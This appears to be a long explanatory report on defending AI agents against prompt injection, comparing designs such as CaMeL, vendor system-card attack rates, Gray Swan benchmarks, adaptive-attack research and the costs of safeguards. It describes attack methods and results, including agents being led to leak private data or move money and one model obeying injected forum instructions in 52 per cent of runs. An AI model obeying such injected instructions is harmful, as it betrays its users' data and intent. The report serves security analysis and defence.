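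The claim that nobody had adopted these designs was therefore too broad by August. It still appears true of what users get by default, and neither Microsoft release contradicts it for Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes or Gemini CLI.

Google says that the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which doesn't see page content. However, the critic can only veto actions that Gemini's planning model proposes after reading the page. It therefore has to recognise harmful actions that would never enter the program in CaMeL. Anthropic's auto mode also withholds tool results from the classifier that reviews commands, but not from the model that writes them. Both companies have isolated only the model that checks actions from untrusted content. This keeps the agent more useful than isolating the model that chooses actions would, because the agent can still read everything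 and change its plan as it goes.

### Why general-purpose agents are the hardest case

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies several designs of this kind to ten applications. According to its summary, the patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences depend on current language models (passage reproduced in Conffab, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). Companies sell ChatGPT and Claude Code largely on their ability to take on arbitrary tasks, so restricting that ability is a serious loss for them.

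Designs with stronger guarantees have the most difficulty with tasks in which the agent's next action depends on what it reads. Costa and colleagues put 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks in this category and about 43 per cent of its banking and Slack tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES, one such design, blocks the resulting payments as intended, so the user's task fails. If a user tells an assistant to do whatever a letting agent's email requires, the user is asking for something these designs forbid. A coding agent faces the same problem whenever an error message determines its next command.

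Villa and Tan make a similar objection to using CaMeL on the web, where an agent often can't plan its clicks until it has seen the page. Prismata avoids this problem by filtering each new page, but it must rely on a model to select the controls the task needs.

### Who writes the policies and labels?

Even when a task suits the design, someone has to decide which senders, recipients and data to trust. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users would have to write and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles to think through such policies himself. With a strict policy, users also get more approval requests, which they tend to grant without much thought.

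Developers can write the policies instead, but the work grows with the number of tools. To add a server to its experimental gateway for labels, Microsoft requires a description of the structure of each tool's output, a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and a policy for the tool. A company could do this once for an assistant with five tools, but it can't do it in advance for a product that lets users connect any tool they like.

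Many tools also return a single block of text instead of separate, typed fields. If an email tool returns the sender, date and message together, the developer has to treat the whole result as untrusted, and the planning model loses information it could safely have used. Separate fields would let the developer trust the date and hide the message. Microsoft suggests inferring rough labels from annotations that some tools already carry, such as whether a tool only reads data and whether it contacts outside systems.

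CaMeL's use of Python creates a further engineering problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python make it hard to analyse a program in advance and to give strong guarantees about where data flows. It proposes replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security. That would make the programs easier to check, but CaMeL uses Python partly because language models already write it well.

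In Agent Framework, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so an injection in its output can pass the checks. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but once the main model read the output of one unlabelled tool, FIDES would treat the rest of the run as untrusted and could block actions the user wanted.

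## How well do the shipped defences work?

Mainstream products don't separate reading from acting by default, so their defences make a successful injection less likely but don't rule it out. Developers measure the remaining risk as an attack success rate and publish it mainly in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that accompany a new model. The same attacks on the same model can produce a rate below 1 per cent or above 30 per cent, depending on what the developer counts.

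### Attempts and scenarios

According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested the model as a coding agent by giving an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56 per cent), but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5 per cent). The success rate per attempt is the better guide to how likely a single injection is to work. The rate per scenario describes a persistent attacker, and would be lower if the attacker had only ten attempts at each.

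Anthropic reports both figures for three surfaces, the settings in which the model works. These are the results for Opus 5 when it reasons before acting:

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards: attempts | Without safeguards: scenarios | With safeguards: attempts | With safeguards: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56 per cent | 13 of 40 | 0.18 per cent | 4 of 40 |
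| Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54 per cent | 1 of 14 | 0.25 per cent | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70 per cent | 11 of 129 | 0 | 0 of 129 |

For coding and screen control, the safeguards are the probes that scan tool results. For browsing, Anthropic used auto mode, which adds the classifier that can block an action.

Attacks on coding and screen control succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt, but the weaknesses differ. In screen control, all of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. Coding had about three times as many successes, spread across 13 scenarios.

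### Surface, settings, safeguards and attacker

A model can resist prompt injection well on one surface and poorly on another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 0.45 per cent of attempts in coding and 29.7 per cent in browsing. The surface may not explain the whole gap, because Anthropic used different attackers. It tested coding with Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. Professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks, and Anthropic chose environments in which the attacks would always reach the model.

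Whether Claude Opus 4.8 reasons before acting also affects how often attacks succeed, but the effect differs by task. In coding, the attack success rate was 7.03 per cent with reasoning and 17.44 per cent without it. In browsing, reasoning raised the rate from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent.

Safeguards can make more difference than a new model. With auto mode on, one of 1,290 browser attempts succeeded against the older Opus 4.8, whereas 3.70 per cent succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards. However, Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, where the probes are always on, so no customer uses it without safeguards. Anthropic tested the bare model and auto mode, but not the probes alone. The rate for a Cowork customer who doesn't use auto mode presumably lies between the bare-model and auto-mode rates.

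Anthropic describes its test conditions as generous to the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and each attempt risks detection. However, the coding test was easier for Opus 5 in one respect, because Anthropic used Shade after it had practised on earlier models. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

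### What happens when the attacker tries again

OpenAI's August 2026 rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05 per cent for direct injections and 3.77 per cent for indirect ones, count attempts. An attacker who can send one email can usually send ten. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

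With p = 0.0377 and k = 10, this gives 1 − 0.9623¹⁰ ≈ 0.32. The attacker would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in ten emails, although each email would have about a 96% chance of failing.

Measured success rates often rise more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. VentureBeat reported some earlier results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6 per cent by the eighth attempt and been almost exactly 100 per cent by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. In a constrained coding environment, none of the attacks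 worked in 200 attempts.

The two graphical-interface rates correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and 14 is also the number of scenarios in the screen-control test for Opus 5. If Anthropic used a set of that size for both, three scenarios held out against 200 attempts each, even without safeguards. The chance of success therefore varies between scenarios, and the formula has to allow for that. If pᵢ is the chance in scenario i, the expected share of scenarios broken after k attempts is the average over all scenarios of:

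1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose an attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time in 10 scenarios and never succeeds in another 90. The average success rate is 3 per cent, so the simple formula predicts that an attacker will break 26 per cent of the scenarios within ten attempts at each. The correct figure is just under 10 per cent, because the attacker can break only the 10 weak scenarios and will break nearly all of them.

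Results for an earlier model follow this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7 per cent for one strong attack, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be about 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within 100. The first few repeats therefore helped the attacker nearly as much as independence would predict, but later ones helped much less.

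For GPT-5.6 Sol, 32 per cent is therefore a ceiling as long as the attacker repeats attempts of the same quality. An attacker who learns from failures could exceed it. Deep and colleagues' attacker, for instance, succeeded suddenly after long periods of failure, which no calculation from a single-attempt rate would have predicted.

### OpenAI's attacker and other people's attacks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent for Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections.

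OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train Astra and to test it, so the gain may be partly specific to that attacker. In a second test in the same card, Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its own competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated rate of success within 15 attempts was 27.0 per cent against Sol and 8.5 per cent against Astra.

Astra is clearly better on both tests, so its training carried over to attacks that OpenAI hadn't written. But the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell only to about one-third, compared with one-eighteenth for OpenAI's own. Part of the difference arises because Gray Swan's test counts success within 15 attempts instead of one, which understates the proportional fall. If the attempts were independent, 27.0 and 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts would correspond to about 2.1 and 0.6 per cent per attempt, still a fall only to between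 a quarter and a third. Some of the improvement on OpenAI's test therefore seems likely to be specific to the kind of attacker it uses.

In another test reported in the card, OpenAI gave each model a browsing task with a simulated message board, where other agents had apparently left instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions 52 per cent of the time, about 14 times its 3.77 per cent average on the GPT-Red tests. Astra never followed them. OpenAI classes this as a test of communication between agents, but it is also an indirect injection, since the user hadn't authorised the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke the behaviour, so 52 per cent is not an estimate of the rate in normal use. The result does show that a model with a low average can still fail very often in a scenario refined to make it fail.

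### A public competition and the benchmark built on it

Comparing companies requires a shared set of attacks, and the main source is a series of public competitions run by Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of these competitions, in which members of the public tried to hijack AI agents in environments set up in advance. The paper is a collaboration between researchers at Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

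GPT-5.6 resisted every saved attack that OpenAI replayed from the competition, so Gray Swan has to keep collecting new ones. Gray Swan worked with the two government bodies and several developers on a follow-up with 28 new scenarios. Participants looked for injections that would cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, deleting files or moving money. The organisers removed duplicates from the submissions and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Anthropic now reports results on this set of attacks instead of an older benchmark, where its models had nearly reached the best possible score.

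The table gives the chance that at least one of up to 15 attacks succeeds.

| Model | Attack set | Who ran the test | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 2.0 per cent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 2.6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 5.5 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 5.9 per cent |
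| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 16.5 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 20.0 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 30.4 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 43.9 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks | Gray Swan, for OpenAI's card | 27.0 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks | Gray Swan, for OpenAI's card | 8.5 per cent |

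A single attack succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against Sol. Anthropic points out that one attack on Sol was more likely to work than 15 on Opus 5. Sol's result is another case of uneven vulnerability. If each attempt had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 38 per cent, nearly double the 20.0 per cent that Anthropic measured.

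### How far companies can be compared

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice in the table, with rates of 20.0 and 27.0 per cent. The larger attack set includes material from a later competition and seems to be harder, although differences in how each company ran the test could also have contributed to the gap. Whatever the cause, Astra's 8.5 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent do not show that Astra is four times as easy to attack.

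Sol can serve as a rough common reference. Astra's rate was a little under one-third of Sol's on the larger set, and Opus 5's was one-tenth of Sol's on the smaller one. This suggests Opus 5 is ahead, but the comparison depends on the harder set raising every model's rate in the same proportion, which nobody has shown.

The news site The Decoder has compared Astra's 8.5 per cent, which comes from OpenAI's system card, with 4.8 per cent for Opus 5. The Opus 5 figure does not appear in the prompt-injection section of Anthropic's card, which gives 2.0 per cent for 15 attempts. The 4.8 per cent might come from a run on the larger set, but until someone identifies its source, it is a poor basis for ranking the two models.

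Anthropic's comparison with its rivals used the same attacks on every model. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the rivals' public services may have included some, which should have favoured the rivals. But models that participants attacked directly during the competition will tend to score worse than models they never attacked, so Anthropic says Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable. Anthropic was also testing its own competitors, so the results warrant some caution even where the method looks fair.

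Models can rank differently depending on the test. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, so Sol did worst. On Gray Swan's attacks, Sol did best, and Luna was more than twice as easy to attack as Sol. Among Anthropic's models, Sonnet 5 was more robust than Opus 5 in coding and browsing without safeguards, but less robust on Gray Swan's benchmark. Customers choosing between models should therefore look for a test that resembles their intended use.

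In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that its injection tests include the product's fallback behaviour. When a blocking classifier stops a request, the older Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. Including the fallback makes the tests closer to what customers get, but a rate reported for Fable 5.1 may partly measure Opus 4.8, so it can't be compared directly with a rate for a model that answered every request itself.

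OpenAI's older system cards are even harder to compare with Anthropic's, and the cards the two companies published in spring 2026 had no figures that measured the same thing. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April, had one section on prompt injection, which reported the share of known attacks on connected services that the model resisted. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models do too well on it. Anthropic's May card gave attack success rates per attempt and per scenario.

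### Gemini and the open models

For Google's newest models, the most useful figures come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public tracker launched in December 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates of successful injection, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models came close behind. The tracker includes Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, but iAfrica does not give its exact injection score.

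Opus 5's earlier result of 2.0 per cent is lower than either Gemini figure, but Anthropic measured it on the 1,130 attacks from earlier in the year. Gray Swan may have used newer attacks for the tracker, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The gap between these models and some open ones is too large for such differences to explain. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that runs an open model on its own servers also has to supply the probes, classifiers and permission checks that come with a finished product.

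Models with low attack success rates on one benchmark have still been successfully attacked on others. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that the security company PromptArmor published in November 2026, tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, and says its benchmark is the only one known to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. That is no longer true, because Gray Swan reported a 2.5 per cent success rate against Carbon a month later. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but its results are easier to verify because it checks whether attacks succeeded with ordinary software instead of a model.

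### When the attacker studies the defence

Gray Swan's benchmarks replay attacks that people wrote earlier, often against other models. A determined attacker would study the defence in use and revise the attack until it worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined how much this difference matters.

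"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some added instructions or markings to the prompt, some retrained the model, some filtered the text, and the rest hid a secret in the prompt to check whether the model was still following its original task. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with methods that repeatedly propose an attack, observe how the defended system responds, and use the result to improve the next attempt. One automated method followed the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. The researchers also ran a competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants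 and a prize fund of 20,000 dollars.

Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences tested, and human attackers beat all of them. The near-zero attack success rates originally reported came from tests using attacks that took no account of the defence.

Only some of these results apply to shipped products. Most of the 12 defences were research prototypes, and the researchers attacked each one separately. Two have commercial counterparts, Spotlighting and Model Armor, a filter that Google Cloud sells. The results are strong evidence against relying on either alone. They don't show how often attacks on Chrome would succeed, because an attack that gets past Spotlighting there still has to get past the critic, the origin restrictions and the user.

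Anthropic cites the paper when warning that testing against fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it uses Shade partly for that reason. Its earlier system cards also reported on a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the company's latest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the card lacks the evidence closest to a real adaptive attack.

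The figures of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 8.5 per cent for Astra are both for attackers who reuse existing material. They are reasonable estimates for a criminal who copies attacks that already worked on other models, but are probably too low for someone prepared to spend weeks on one product.

### From a benchmark rate to a breach

TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in test environments and not the probability of a breach in production. To estimate breaches, a company would also need to know how often its agent reads an injection and how often a successful one leads to harm. The expected number of breaches is:

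injections read × attack success rate × chance that a success causes harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's assistants read 10,000 injected emails a year and that one successful injection in ten causes harm. The company should expect about 38 harmful breaches a year at a success rate of 3.77 per cent, and about two at 0.21 per cent. That improvement is worthwhile, but if the assistant can't send mail or load outside addresses, the share of successful injections that cause harm may be close to zero whatever the success rate.

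Benchmarks can overstate the danger. Their organisers pick attacks that have already worked somewhere, and Anthropic chose browser environments in which the agent was sure to encounter the injection. A real agent may never open the page that contains the injection, and much of what it reads will contain none. Tests of a model alone also leave out the safeguards that customers have.

Benchmarks can also understate the risk because they average over many attacks, while a criminal can test ten versions on a copy of the product and send only the best. Anthropic warns that one injection on a public web page or in a shared document could compromise any agent that processes it. An attack's average success rate might be 0.21 per cent because most versions never work and a few nearly always do. An attacker who finds one of those few can use it against every customer. The formula's answer would still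 be right on average over many attackers, but the breaches would come in clusters.

No browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in any of the 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, up to 2.3 per cent of such situations could still be vulnerable, at the 95 per cent confidence level. But Anthropic chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, so the true share for another mix of tasks could be higher or lower.

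### Which figures have outsiders checked?

Outsiders have checked the models more often than the complete products.

| Result | Who wrote the attacks | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05 and 3.77 per cent | OpenAI's automated attacker | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, 0.21 per cent | OpenAI's automated attacker | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts | Competition participants | Gray Swan, with OpenAI |
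| Claude Opus 5, 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts | Competition participants | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, no success in the browser with auto mode | Professional red-teamers | Anthropic |
| Claude Code and Codex, 720 attempts each | Trajectory Labs | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, 2.3 and 2.5 per cent within 15 attacks | Gray Swan's benchmark | Gray Swan |

OpenAI's lowest figures have the least outside support because only OpenAI can use GPT-Red. Sol's Gray Swan results don't contradict its 3.77 per cent, but they can't confirm it because they come from different attacks. The UK and US government bodies helped build the benchmark on which Anthropic reports its 2.0 per cent. Their involvement is a reason to trust the test's design, but it doesn't make the score an independent finding.

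The tracker is the closest thing to an independent comparison. Gray Swan says that it funds its own public evaluations and controls what it publishes. It also supplies Anthropic with an attack tool, works with OpenAI on testing, and developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. These ties are a reason to want a second evaluator, but they haven't obviously led to favourable results, since Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection.

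The Trajectory Labs test used the coding agents that people run, but Anthropic commissioned it. In the browser test, no attacks succeeded with every safeguard on. This is the strongest claim any of these companies makes for a finished product, and so far the only evidence for it is Anthropic's own test.

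## How are the costs and benefits of a defence weighed?

Anthropic had every safeguard switched on in the browser test in which no attack succeeded. A developer could run every product that way, but safeguards cost something on each task, and nobody attacks most tasks. For the email assistant, the costs would look like this:

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Lost task success | The assistant can't arrange a delivery because a policy blocks mail to a new courier |
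| Over-refusal | It declines to summarise a newsletter about prompt injection |
| Delay | The user waits while a classifier reads each message |
| Computation | The developer pays to run the classifier as well as the main model |
| Engineering work | Staff write policies, retrain classifiers and repair features that the defence breaks |
| Interruptions | The user has to approve harmless messages |

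A drop in task success can outweigh the other factors, which is one reason CaMeL and similar designs are rare. Smaller losses of quality are easier to miss. For example, IH-Challenge training left science scores unchanged but made users like the answers less.

### What a classifier costs to run

Some of the best figures on computation come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not target injections, but a similarly built injection classifier should add about as much computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the original version added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

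*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has since greatly reduced the computation the system needs. A probe that reuses the main model's calculations now screens every exchange with almost no extra computation, and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier. On real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. It needed 3.5 per cent of the computation of the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation added about a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1 per cent.

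The savings didn't weaken the protection. In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, attackers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, a lower rate than for any of the older systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

Delay also varies widely. The Decoder reported that BrowseSafe, a detector built by the AI search company Perplexity for browser agents, took less than half a second, while large reasoning models doing the same job took 2 to 20 seconds. A product can avoid some of the delay. Gemini in Chrome runs its classifier while the main model plans the next step, and Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without the action classifier, so the check doesn't slow routine coding.

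A larger model doesn't necessarily raise fewer false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on web pages with injections and on clean copies of the same pages. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14 to 15 per cent of the clean copies. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4 to 5 per cent, but its accuracy implies it missed at least a fifth of the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify a quarter or more of the pages. Perplexity's own small detector wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 7.4 per cent, depending on the page format, though it had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection.

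### When a defence pays

A defence is worth having if the losses it prevents exceed its cost, averaged over all tasks:

e × Δp × L > c

Here e is the chance that a task involves an attack, Δp is how much the defence lowers the chance that the attack succeeds, L is the loss from each successful attack, and c is the cost of the defence per task.

Consider a hypothetical assistant that meets an attack in one task in 100,000. Each successful attack costs $2,000, and asking the user to confirm every task would cut the attack success rate by 5 percentage points. The benefit per task is:

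1/100,000 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $0.001

If the user takes five seconds to answer and their time is worth $30 an hour, each confirmation costs about $0.042, or 42 times the benefit.

Suppose that every attack needs a risky action, such as sending mail to a new address, and that only 1 per cent of tasks involve one. If the assistant asks for confirmation only before those actions, it prevents the same losses with one-hundredth of the interruptions. Each confirmation is worth $0.10, more than twice its cost. With these figures, the benefit of asking exceeds the cost if fewer than about 2.4 per cent of tasks involve a risky action.

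This is why products ask for confirmation at sinks instead of at every step. OpenAI says Safe Url steps in only in the "rare cases" where an attack has convinced the model. The advantage of asking rarely is probably larger than calculated, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. But a confirmation at the sink doesn't stop an attack that needs no risky action, such as one that distorts a summary.

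Small costs can outweigh a benefit of $0.001 a task. If a completed task is worth $1 to the user, a defence that makes one more task in 100 fail costs $0.01 a task, ten times the benefit. If the model costs $0.10 a task to run, a classifier that adds 23.7 per cent to that costs $0.024, and one that adds 0.8 per cent costs $0.0008. The cheaper classifier would just pay for itself if it achieved the same fall in attack success and never stopped a legitimate task. Wrongly stopping 0.05 per cent of tasks would add $0.0005 a task and make it a net loss.

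Most engineering costs don't grow with the number of tasks. If a defence provides a benefit worth $0.001 per task, a $2 million project with no other costs would pay for itself after two billion tasks. That volume could be realistic for a widely used assistant, but not for an internal tool at one company.

### How often do agents meet an attack?

All of these results depend on e, and there is little evidence about its real value. The main source is Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. In its April 2026 study, Google searched several snapshots for phrases typical of known injections. Google then used Gemini to classify whether the suspicious text belonged on its page, and people checked the results.

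Most of the injections were pranks, guidance on how to summarise a page, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and many seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

At that rate, malicious injections would roughly triple in a year. But Google compared only two dates and published no counts, so the rise could be anything from a few new pages to thousands. The study suggests that attackers are becoming more interested, but it doesn't provide a value for e.

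Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) counted prompt injections on web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the 27,860 matches, grouping similar ones together. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages came from only 285 hosts, because one site can repeat the same text on thousands of pages.

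Most of these injections could not cause a loss like the one in the example. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search services for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce rubbish. Others were meant to protect personal information or copyright, or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and they appeared on ten pages. Even if all ten pages had come from Common Crawl, an agent reading pages from the archive at random would find one about once in 120 million pages.

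The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest success rate was 8 per cent, for smaller models reading plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was 0.2 to 1.1 per cent. A defence can't reduce a 1 per cent success rate by 5 percentage points, so the example's Δp would be too high for these attacks as well.

On these figures, few defences with serious drawbacks would be worthwhile for an agent that read random web pages and met only these attacks. But an email assistant reads messages that strangers can send directly to its user, and web archives don't contain those messages. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. A search for known phrases will miss an injection written like an ordinary work email, which OpenAI considers the most effective kind.

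Deployed agents do meet injections in normal use. Chen and colleagues examined about 1.09 million suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three models voted on whether each page contained a real injection, and they accepted 58,036 distinct pages, about 150 a day. This is a count, not a rate per task, and it includes injections with harmless aims. About 95 per cent of the suspicious pages failed the vote, so an agent that blocked them all would mostly have blocked pages without a real injection.

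Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated attacks on the open web. But Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

### Why a simple average can mislead

The rule treats L as a single number, but losses vary enormously between attacks. Suppose that 9,999 out of every 10,000 successful attacks cost $100 each, and the remaining one exposes a company's customer records and costs $19 million. The average is still $2,000. A developer who studied 1,000 successful attacks would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing only $100 losses, and would underestimate L by a factor of 20.

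If most of the expected loss from prompt injection comes from a few disasters, a good safety record so far is weak evidence that the average loss is low. SC World noted in a sponsored article from Sophos that no widely understood, company-wide catastrophe had yet occurred. Willison had predicted such a catastrophe for coding agents in 2026, comparing it to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and said in August that he hoped to be proved wrong.

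Even a correct average isn't enough to decide what a particular person or company should do. A large company can absorb many losses of $2,000, but a small one may not survive a single loss of $19 million. The small company may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid that outcome, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

Many losses can also occur at once, because every customer uses the same model. Suppose the hypothetical assistant handles 10 million tasks a day and meets 100 attacks. If each attack has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the losses come to about $10,000 on a typical day. Suppose instead that every attack fails on 19 days out of 20, and on the twentieth an attacker has found wording that always works. That day's loss is $200,000, though the daily average is still $10,000. The attacker would also have a strong incentive to send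 the successful wording more widely, and 1,000 times as many attacks would cost $200 million.

The values of e and Δp depend on how attackers respond. Chen and colleagues found that injections copied from the web rarely worked against some agents. After an automated attacker revised the injections using each agent's responses, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average. Google expects attacks to increase because capable agents are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. If e is low today, that may be partly because attacks are seldom profitable. If developers removed their defences because e was low, attacks would become more profitable and e would probably rise.

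*Building Browser Agents* (2025) says that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company software. This is more useful as a reason to limit the largest possible loss, as well as the average loss, than as a literal rule. No developer has shown a failure rate of zero, so a literal rule would exclude every such agent.

OpenAI makes this point with the example of a customer service agent, human or AI, who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the agent, so ordinary software limits how much the agent can refund. If the limit is $50 per customer, even a perfect lie costs the company at most $50. A developer can set that limit without knowing e or Δp, although a company with many customers would also need a limit on the total. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such manipulation better than a person, but adds that this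 won't always be feasible or cost-effective.

### On by default, optional or sold with a warning

Turning a defence on by default makes sense when nearly every user gains more from it than they lose. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code can easily meet this condition because it replaces approval prompts, and it may burden users less than those prompts did. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). It has also stopped charging users on individual and Team plans for the extra computation used by auto mode's classifier.

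Auto mode also had better safety figures. Among sessions that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. However, neither comparison is an experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work or use Claude more.

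False alarms also do little harm in auto mode, since a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. About 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. That figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. At the 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured among its own staff, a session of 26 actions would have a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistaken block.

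A default that helps the average user can still be worse for some. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. It acknowledges that this is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully review every action. They can keep manual approval, and any default they have already pinned stays in place. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers to give administrators time to review it.

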